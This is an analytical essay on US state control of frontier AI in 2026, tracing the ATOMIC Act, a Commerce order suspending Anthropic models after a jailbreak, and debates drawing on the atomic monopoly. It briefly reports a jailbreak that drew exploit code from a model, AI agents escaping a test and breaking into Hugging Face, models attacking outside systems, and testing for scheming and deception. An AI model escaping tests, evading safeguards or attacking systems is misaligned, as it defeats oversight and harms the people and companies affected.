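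Under the proposed ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would check whether advanced AI models reveal sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or behave deceptively (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). Developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI in the previous five years would have to give the testers secure access. The department would report to Congress within a year and every year after that.

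Deseret News (2026) reports that a developer could also qualify by the amount of computing it had used. The newspaper gives the bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", but a rate cannot measure the total computing that went into a model. This is probably a slip for 10^26 operations in all, which is how a similar Senate bill, S. 2938, counts them, according to the unofficial tracker Congress Docket. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would need

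10^26 / (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days, to reach that total.

By the newspaper's summary, an "AI nuclear incident" would include any of five things:

- generating information or help likely to serve someone in unlawfully developing, acquiring or using a nuclear weapon or nuclear material;
- generating Restricted Data;
- losing control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities;
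- a foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gaining unauthorised access to such a system or interfering with it; and
- "scheming" by an AI system, meaning covert pursuit of its own aims, in connection with nuclear weapons, materials or facilities.

The item on Restricted Data would bring the born-secret rule into AI testing. A model that correctly worked out a secret number during a laboratory test could count as an incident even if only cleared scientists saw the answer. Recording such results would be useful as a warning, but the total number of incidents would be a poor measure of actual harm unless the department separated test results from real-world events.

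Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that lawmakers would discuss those later. He also argued that testing the largest developers would indirectly test smaller ones, because many small companies train their models on the answers of bigger companies' models. But a smaller model trained this way may gain some of the larger model's knowledge without its safeguards, so a good test result for the larger model would be poor evidence that the smaller one is safe.

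The bill went to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee (ExchangeMonitor, *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee*, 2026). It was not among the nuclear bills the House passed in the second week of November 2026, though those dealt with reactors and fuel (Keith, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*, 2026).

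## State control of frontier AI and the appeal to the atomic precedent, 2024–2026

The ATOMIC Act would have officials test AI models for nuclear secrets. People had also been arguing since 2024 over the broader question of whether the government should control the most capable models altogether, and most sides cited the atomic bomb. In 2026 the government took some control. It had no equivalent of the 1946 Act, so it used procurement rules, export law and requests that companies found hard to refuse.

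### The "Manhattan Project" for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of building superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028, partly because start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies. He expected the companies to join through contracts and joint ventures, much as aircraft makers work for the Pentagon.

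In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. The commission wanted the government to give AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority in getting supplies. It did not propose that the government own the results, although the government had owned everything made at Hanford.

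In 2025 the Department of Energy called AI "the next Manhattan Project". Trump made the same comparison that November when he ordered the department to start the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses the department's supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models for research. The mission gave officials no power over models that companies build for themselves.

All three borrowed the wartime project's urgency and public money but left out most of its monopoly. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, lists the Manhattan Project among the comparisons the industry's supporters use to make any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic. Others preferred a later period. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and calls for clear federal rules, which would suit an existing industry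 better than a crash programme would.

### Military contracts and early access

The Pentagon had bought Anthropic's Claude models and wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Procurement law provides for this designation to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. It let officials refuse to buy from Anthropic or bar contractors from using its products in military work, but not decide what the company built or sold to anyone else. Groves did not face this limit, because the Army owned what its contractors made.

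On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to set up a system through which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a draft that Trump rejected in May would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. The signed order allowed up to 30 days, while some people in the industry had wanted 14.

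### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the public, had filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban covered the company's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) noted that evening.

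*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details.

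Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could write the same attack code, including its own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also find the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders could repeat most of the tests because the other models were already available. If the result is right, the order protected very little, since China already had a model that could do what the Amazon report described.

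Officials could still argue that they had to act before they knew this. Anthropic advertised Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and nobody could be sure on 12 June that a small gap in the safeguards would stay small. Judge Warren made much the same argument in 1979 from the "disparity of risk". The June order had the same weakness as his argument, because a minor jailbreak and a disastrous one would both justify it.

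The nationality rule was cruder than the AEC's clearances. The AEC had investigated each person and offered a hearing to those already in the programme. Because of his passport, an Anthropic engineer from an allied country lost access to a model he had helped build. Nationality was also a problem for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that a foreign contractor might reach a controlled model through an internal program that automatically passed his questions to it.

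### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

American law requires a licence to send certain goods and technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously send freely. Lutnick used such a letter, relying on a regulation about military intelligence users, 15 CFR 744.22, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

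Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this basis doubtful. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. The rules on deemed exports also may not apply, because they cover the release of technology or source code, and the department wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Fable users receive answers to their questions without seeing the model's weights or code.

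The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But an expert can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, and the regulations still exempt finished programs from the rule on deemed exports. The order was easier to justify for employees who had access to the weights themselves, because the weights are the model.

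Other legal powers would not have helped Lutnick any more. The Biden administration had planned an export-control category for model weights, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025. The president's sanctions powers cover some online services, but Congress has forbidden their use against "informational materials", which might include an AI model's answers.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and whether the department had followed the consultation process in the statute. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge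 of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

Members could ask such questions publicly because they had learned of the order from the company and the press. Bloomberg had published the letter within four days. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could rarely ask such questions in public.

### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, roughly 100 companies and federal agencies according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and both models returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that his department had worked with the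 company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The company also promised the government several things that no statute required, including earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, and a large allocation of computing power. Anthropic had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this anyway. In its June statement, it had supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress created a "transparent, fair, clear" process for using it.

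Withdrawing the order did not settle whether Lutnick had the power to issue it. The next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty and probably have to comply before any judge could rule.

### Government approval of OpenAI's customers

By 25 June the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

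OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day for around 20 companies. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The publication doubted that such a review was voluntary. In a milder public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. It called the arrangement temporary and hoped for a broad release within weeks.

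The only legal authority for the request was the voluntary system in the June executive order. But OpenAI received it while Anthropic's two best models were still offline, so its managers could see what the government might do to a company that released a model officials disliked. The 1946 Act gave the AEC far greater powers, but it also set out what the commission could refuse and on what grounds, while OpenAI's customers had no such rules to consult.

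Later that summer the administration declined to publish its long-awaited framework for access to frontier models, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht recounts in *Locked Down*. This left companies in a similar position to the Pennsylvania physicists in 1946, who could not see the rules their reviewers applied.

### Allies and the June order

Lutnick made no exception for allied countries. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but on 12 June Anthropic had to exclude its staff as foreign nationals. Britain had similarly lost access to American atomic plants in 1946, after its scientists had helped build the bomb, but that exclusion lasted twelve years.

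Britain and the European Union were already trying to depend less on American AI. Solicitors Journal (2026) describes a new British fund for domestic AI companies and a European Commission proposal, published earlier in June, to expand European data centres and steer public buyers towards European cloud providers. The order did not cause either policy, though the journal expected Brussels to see it as a vindication. It advised lawyers to ask clients what they would do if a model suddenly became unavailable. Under many suppliers' standard terms, a government order excuses the supplier from providing the service, but the customer must still pay.

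The same article compares the order with American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which failed because strong encryption programs spread around the world anyway. Those controls mainly hurt American companies. Frontier AI is easier to withhold because customers reach the model through the developer's computers, and running a copy would take a data centre. But freely available models have usually caught up within months. An ally denied the best American model could use one of these, including Chinese ones, whereas Britain in 1946 had no other country to turn to for a plutonium plant.

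A milder form of the exclusion continued after the order ended. The first approval for Mythos 5 covered only American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its foreign partners could regain access to the model.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The public mood changed after July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had attacked outside companies' systems three times during tests. At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* calls the accord voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", but it created no legally enforceable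 duty.

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal work on AI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The force's leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary.

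The force is a committee with nothing like the AEC's powers. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. If that period began on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February 2027. Under its charter, the force is to suggest ways to respond to hacks and other incidents "under existing authorities", so in the short term more orders like Lutnick's are more likely than a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

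Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development, and he compares AI with aviation rather than nuclear technology. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The AEC was likewise responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe, and Congress eventually split the agency.

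In early November Anthropic was promoting its own draft of a federal law. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) reports in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the draft would let regulators block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. He takes these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is unfair, because other laws would still apply to those harms, but the thresholds show how far the company's idea of regulation is from public ownership.

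### Who should own the models

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that the state should own AI that its makers compare with nuclear weapons. He thinks competing companies and governments cannot restrain themselves, because each expects a less careful rival to win. His precedents are government ownership of nuclear weapons and the IAEA's inspections of civilian nuclear plants. He admits that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed because it asked the one country with the bomb to give up its advantage in return for a promise.

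Daalder suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. A government that would not let Europeans use Fable 5 in June would probably not let them buy the company, and a European Anthropic would still have to compete with OpenAI and Google. His account of the atomic precedent covers only who held the bombs. He calls the state the "custodian" of dangerous material but leaves out how the AEC treated the uranium miners and the patients injected with plutonium when no outsider could check on it.

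Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without paying their owners. He distrusts the executives' honesty and intentions, and sees whether a few rich men should hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction as a question of sovereignty. He would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, so he would need more than that law. Even under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, inventors who lost their patents could ask for an award.

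Ackerman also objects that AI is becoming embedded in the "Security State", but the atomic history complicates his case for public ownership. Public ownership put nuclear technology under the control of officials and generals, and voters could not even find out how many bombs the country had. A nationalised AI company would probably work for the agencies Ackerman distrusts unless Congress wrote strong rules on openness into its founding law.

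Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership, including part-ownership, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it just before the June order, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies and officials had reportedly discussed taking shares in them. Thierer expects that under government ownership, officials would choose which companies and designs succeed, and companies would spend their effort pleasing officials. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Its reforming chairman concluded that the industry had captured the board and that Congress should abolish it. Thierer also warns about speech, because a government with a stake in an AI company could press it to change its models' answers.

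Thierer never mentions atomic energy. Some of its history would support his argument, such as companies' reluctance to spend their own money on atomic research and the Joint Committee's closeness to the AEC. But he would also have to deal with a technology that hardly anyone wanted to leave to competing firms. The taxes and general regulation he recommends instead of government ownership would do little about a model that can help attack a power grid.

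James Erwin, of the campaign group Americans for Tax Reform, uses the AEC as a warning because it put bombs before electricity. He is right about its priorities, though cheap coal also held nuclear power back. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a more useful distinction, as summarised by TBPN Digest (2026). He argues that the government built the bomb through top-down control, whereas private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China. In 1942 Groves had no atomic industry to take over, so he did not risk driving its experts away.

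### Control without ownership

Soft nationalisation, in which the government directs companies through orders, contracts and access rules, is closer to what happened in 2026. Thierer uses the phrase differently, to mean shareholdings and profit-sharing. Aschenbrenner had forecast something like the 2026 arrangement, and there is a good atomic precedent for it, since private companies ran Oak Ridge and Hanford for the government. The financing is very different, however, because private investors have paid for most AI data centres and will expect a return.

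Leicht expects the government's control to tighten regardless of what anyone prefers. He argues that no state will let dangerous capabilities spread to everyone with a computer, and that officials will not accept assurances that a safeguard will probably hold. AI companies depend on vulnerable investments and on the government's goodwill, and the government depends on the companies for its strategic lead. He also thinks such control could last, because the state could use the best AI to monitor chips and watch for rival projects. Groves had no comparable way to find out how much uranium the Soviet Union was mining.

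He proposes dividing the power before it becomes concentrated, sharing it between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. He draws his examples from tanks, supercomputers and encryption but omits the atomic case, which comes closest to a test of his proposal. The AEC was a civilian agency but still hid its medical experiments, and the congressional committee that oversaw it usually asked for more bombs and reactors. The atomic system mostly lacked outside bodies, the third part of his plan. The Super Intelligence Force is also weak on the first two parts, since an intelligence chief leads it and none of its named members is a legislator.

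## Which lessons carry over to AI

People on all sides of the argument over AI cite the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history or institutions to give advice about AI. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up their reference lists. She left out works that discussed the comparison without looking closely at a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations.

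Hatz's main finding is that the comparison with nuclear technology can be useful even where nobody could copy the policy. Some authors borrow concepts from nuclear history. One group adapted "mutual assured destruction" into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Others draw warnings from that history, or point to radical plans that statesmen once took seriously. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the two technologies differ.

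Her sample favours this conclusion, because most people who write a whole paper on nuclear lessons already think there are some. The review is therefore a better guide to how people use the analogy than to whether they are right. The historian Adam Tooze is more hostile, arguing in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually come away with a comforting story, such as an arms race that governments managed. An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika published in Russian translation, objects that the analogy overstates the success of nuclear governance, which is still in dispute. Both objections apply better to the Cold War as a whole than to the American monopoly, which lasted only four years.

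A lesson from the monopoly applies to AI only if the conditions that made it true of nuclear technology also hold for AI. The table shows the results of this test for six lessons.

| Lesson | What happened in the atomic case | What it depended on | Does AI meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments can control a technology through a scarce input | Control of ore failed, but control of fissile material mostly worked | Every bomb needs fissile material, which takes large plants to make | Partly. Training the best models takes many advanced chips, but anyone can copy a finished model |
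| Secrecy gives only a limited lead | Spies passed on the main ideas within about two years | Rivals still had to build plants after learning the secrets | The lead would probably be shorter, because rivals already have data centres |
| A few people end up deciding | Officials kept costs and plans from Congress and voters | One owner, and facts that outsiders could not check | Largely, though the few are mostly company executives |
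| An agency that promotes a technology regulates it weakly | The AEC judged the safety of reactors it wanted companies to build | Officials who needed the industry to grow | Largely. The US government wants to lead in AI and has no separate AI regulator |
| Overseers who must keep secrets cannot appeal to voters | The Joint Committee could correct the AEC only in private | The most important facts were secret | Less for released models, more for unreleased ones |
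| Rivals refuse controls that preserve another country's lead | The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 | The rival could build the technology itself | Yes, in the case of China |

### Chips and uranium

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and Britain could never have kept control of the world's uranium ore. The production plants gave them firmer control over the technology. Ord distinguishes "insight", which talented people can produce suddenly, from "grind", which takes money and labour. A rival could steal the insight but still had to do the grind itself. By his figures, all the Manhattan Project's scientific work accounted for only 8 per cent of its spending.

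Training a leading AI model also takes a lot of laborious processing, in data centres full of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that governments can control chips because, unlike data and algorithms, they are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. They also admit two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation. Nuclear history also has no equivalent to publishing a model's weights, which lets other people copy the model for the price of a hard disk and run it without training it.

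In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) argues that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that officials can monitor. He considers the rules for genetic engineering a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to get. A system could move from the first group to the second as soon as its developer published the weights, so a government that relied on chip controls would also need some say over publication.

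Chip controls also achieve less than nuclear controls when they succeed. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even one old bomb changes its standing. A country short of chips, by contrast, gets a weaker model or a good one later. That may still be worth something, because if a new model can find flaws in power grid software, a few months' delay gives engineers time to repair them.

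The history of the centrifuge suggests that such controls might not last. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. American, British and Soviet engineers tried it during the war and gave up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with existing engineering techniques, and according to Ord it was about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A policy that relied on spotting plants as large as those at Oak Ridge would have been looking for the wrong kind of plant.

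AI researchers also keep finding ways to do more with less computing. If, for illustration, they halved the computing needed for a given result every year, they would match the centrifuge's 50-fold gain in about 5.6 years (log₂ 50). A commentary published on China-US Focus notes that Chinese researchers made breakthroughs in algorithms despite American restrictions on chips. The same researchers might have done more with more chips, so this does not prove the restrictions useless.

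Even with centrifuges, a country needs a plant, and others can sometimes find it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations. The inspectors could check declared facilities well enough, but they needed outsiders to tell them about hidden ones. Baker, also in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones if they focus on chips and develop their methods in advance.

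### How fast secrets leak

Ord estimates that key ideas took between about two months and two years to leak from the American and British atomic programmes. Two of his cases fall near the ends of that range. The Maud Committee finished its plan for a British bomb in July 1941, and in September John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary. American chemists isolated plutonium in early 1941, but the Soviet programme learned only in March 1943 that reactors could produce it for a bomb.

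Attempts to hide a fact sometimes drew attention to it. The first version of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line noticed the missing sentence and realised that the problem mattered.

Ord uses this record to argue against a proposal to build more powerful AI systems first and work out how to control them just before they reach strong general intelligence. He argues that even a developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would have rivals close behind and almost no time left for safety work, so research on control has to proceed alongside the development of more powerful systems. He concedes that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could recruit from a large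 pool of communist sympathisers. But he thinks a belief in open technology could similarly motivate leakers.

The atomic case is only partial evidence that leaks help rivals catch up quickly. Soviet agents had the implosion design in 1945, but the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Many AI companies could avoid this kind of delay, so Ord's warning applies more strongly to AI. A rival that learned a better training method could try it at once on chips it already owned, and a thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished product.

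The essay *Nuclear espionage and AI governance* finds that the Manhattan Project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about stopping spies. Several agencies shared the work of catching spies, and the project could not be selective about whom it hired. A government that took over AI research in a hurry would have the same hiring problem, because it would need most of the leading companies' current staff, including the kind of foreigners whom the June 2026 order shut out.

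A state monopoly over AI would also start late. Soviet scientists overlooked the neptunium paper that slipped past the American physicists' censorship in 1940, and found it only three years later, when they went looking after reading their spies' reports on plutonium. AI papers have many more readers who know what to look for. Experts at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable (2026) began by noting that states developed nuclear technology and kept tight control of it, while private companies dominate AI research. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is too late for a government monopoly because the main organisations, the intellectual property and the money are all private. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says the American state has declined from "sovereign owner" to "mere tenant".

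Secrecy over the whole field, like that imposed on nuclear technology in 1946, would therefore do more harm than it did then and protect less. Narrower secrecy may be workable. Companies already keep the weights of their best models secret for commercial reasons, and a government could help guard them without restricting what anyone publishes. But freely available models have usually caught up within months, so the protection would soon lose much of its value.

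### What the monopoly's defenders credit it with

Defenders of the atomic monopoly can point out that it put elected civilians in control of the bomb and that, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

The ownership rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 established civilian control, which did not need secrecy except over the weapons themselves. AI models, by contrast, are already in the hands of civilians at private companies. A state takeover could increase military influence over them, since defence and intelligence agencies would be among the first to want them. Congress could prevent this only by writing civilian control into the law, as McMahon's committee did.

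Secrecy is a poor explanation for why terrorists haven't built a nuclear bomb, because even without it they would need fissile material. Ord considers the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, easy to design compared with the rest of the Manhattan Project. A group with enough highly enriched uranium could therefore build one without most of the AEC's secrets.

Secrecy about enrichment and implosion may have helped a little by slowing the spread of the bomb to more countries, any of which might have lost material to thieves. But the main obstacles to building a bomb are that fissile material is hard to make and that governments guard it. Someone who wants to misuse a published AI model faces no obstacle that large. They need computers and, for some purposes, such as making a biological weapon, a laboratory and the skill to use it.

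### Company heads as sole decision-makers

Few people made the decisions in the atomic programme because the government owned everything and told outsiders very little. Power over AI may be concentrated even without state ownership, although opponents of nationalisation could conclude otherwise from this history. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A company head also decides alone whether to release a model that could harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, through what others did with it.

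Unlike AI executives, who answer to investors, the president has to win an election. Congress can impeach him, the cabinet can begin to remove him under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Gibbons accepts that there are doubts about how these safeguards would work in practice. AI companies also depend on distributing their models widely and quickly, whereas governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons in their own custody. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company.

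Her comparison implies that rejecting a state monopoly does not by itself disperse power. It may only leave the decisions with a different small group of people. A customer who distrusts one AI company can use another, but this does little to protect people who aren't customers. If one company releases a model that helps criminals attack hospitals, patients can be harmed however careful its competitors are.

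Still, private ownership provides one check that the atomic system lacked, because company heads and officials are more likely to restrain each other if neither side owns everything. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company could sue, and according to Gibbons, the courts have found the designation unlawful. Du Pont, which ran Hanford during the war, could not have fought the Army over its use of plutonium, because Du Pont owned none of it.

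AI executives encourage the comparison with the bomb. The *Foreign Affairs* essay in Minval Politika reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself with Leo Szilard. But Szilard had no company and no power to release anything. He could only try to persuade his colleagues and the government, and often failed.

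### The Act of 1954 as a model for AI

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in The National Interest that the United States should learn from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies into the industry under a single federal regulator. They credit this framework with letting Americans safely lead in civilian and military nuclear technology for generations. They also stress that Congress changed the law after the American monopoly had ended. Eisenhower had just told the United Nations that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone".

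The Act had an advantage over the way officials handled AI in 2026. A company that wanted to build a reactor knew it needed a licence and which agency would decide. Anthropic and OpenAI received a letter and a request whose legal basis was doubtful or missing. A statute with published standards would let companies plan and let courts decide whether officials had followed it.

De La Bruyère and Picarsic leave out the AEC's conflict between promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. The same conflict could easily arise with AI, because American officials want the country's AI companies to beat China's. An agency responsible for both promoting AI and keeping it safe would have to explain every strict decision to people counting on rapid progress.

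Several works in Hatz's review prefer the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing when the AEC broke up. They recommend one outside body with a clear mandate and enough technical expertise to follow a system from development to use. One group would also adopt "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that their work keeps certain risks below preset limits. This is harder for AI because nobody can yet calculate the chance that a new model will deceive its users, whereas nuclear engineers can calculate many of the ways a pump or valve might fail.

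The 1954 licensing system also depended on the monopoly that came before it. The government owned all reactor fuel until 1964, so a company that ignored the AEC would have had no fuel. An AI regulator would start without this kind of leverage over companies that already own their chips. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, tries to create some. Named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, it combines domestic regulation with sharing the benefits of AI and denying chips to countries that stay outside the agreement. This would give the participating governments some control over other countries, but they would still need domestic laws to regulate their own companies.

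### Overseers who cannot speak

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew more about atomic energy than anyone else in Congress but was less free to discuss it. Its position depended on how much was secret. With AI models that the public can use, such as Fable 5, anyone willing to test them can learn most of the relevant facts.

Only the company and any testers it admits can examine an unreleased model, and both may have agreed to keep what they learn confidential. Official testing for nuclear or cyberattack skills would add government secrets to commercial ones. If Congress passed the ATOMIC Act, for example, the yearly reports might contain Restricted Data, and the members who understood them best would be in much the same position as Stuart Symington in 1973.

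Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose that private auditors check a company's management and security under public supervision, while public bodies carry out the tests that matter most for safety. This would let more people notice a mistake, but it would not help voters unless the testers could publish some of their findings. A reasonable rule would be to announce whether a model had crossed a stated limit and keep secret only how it did so. The AEC's commissioners made a similar distinction about the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

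### Controls that a rival could accept

The Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected, would have given an international authority control of the world's fissionable raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous atomic work. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for its failure, including Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty and excessive secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, as Hatz summarises them, focus on Soviet leaders' belief that the plan was an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Rivals today would see an AI agreement that preserved one country's lead in the same way.

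Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that China has already reacted with suspicion to American calls for an AI slowdown. China has the strongest reason to be suspicious because it has capable AI companies of its own and is a main target of American restrictions on chips.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the much more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In their view, the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a benefit in keeping the bomb from anyone else. They doubt that the leading AI powers will agree on much until those powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

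Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* puts more weight on the fear that other countries would get nuclear weapons. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, might have them by 1973, and that the cost of a bomb might then fall by a factor of two to five. The United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate tacitly to prevent this spread, and negotiations started in earnest in 1965.

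The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different advice about AI. If agreement requires mutual vulnerability, the United States and China may have to wait until neither can hope to win. If a shared fear of third parties is enough, they could agree sooner on something limited, such as keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists. A limited agreement looks more promising because neither government would have to give up its own models.

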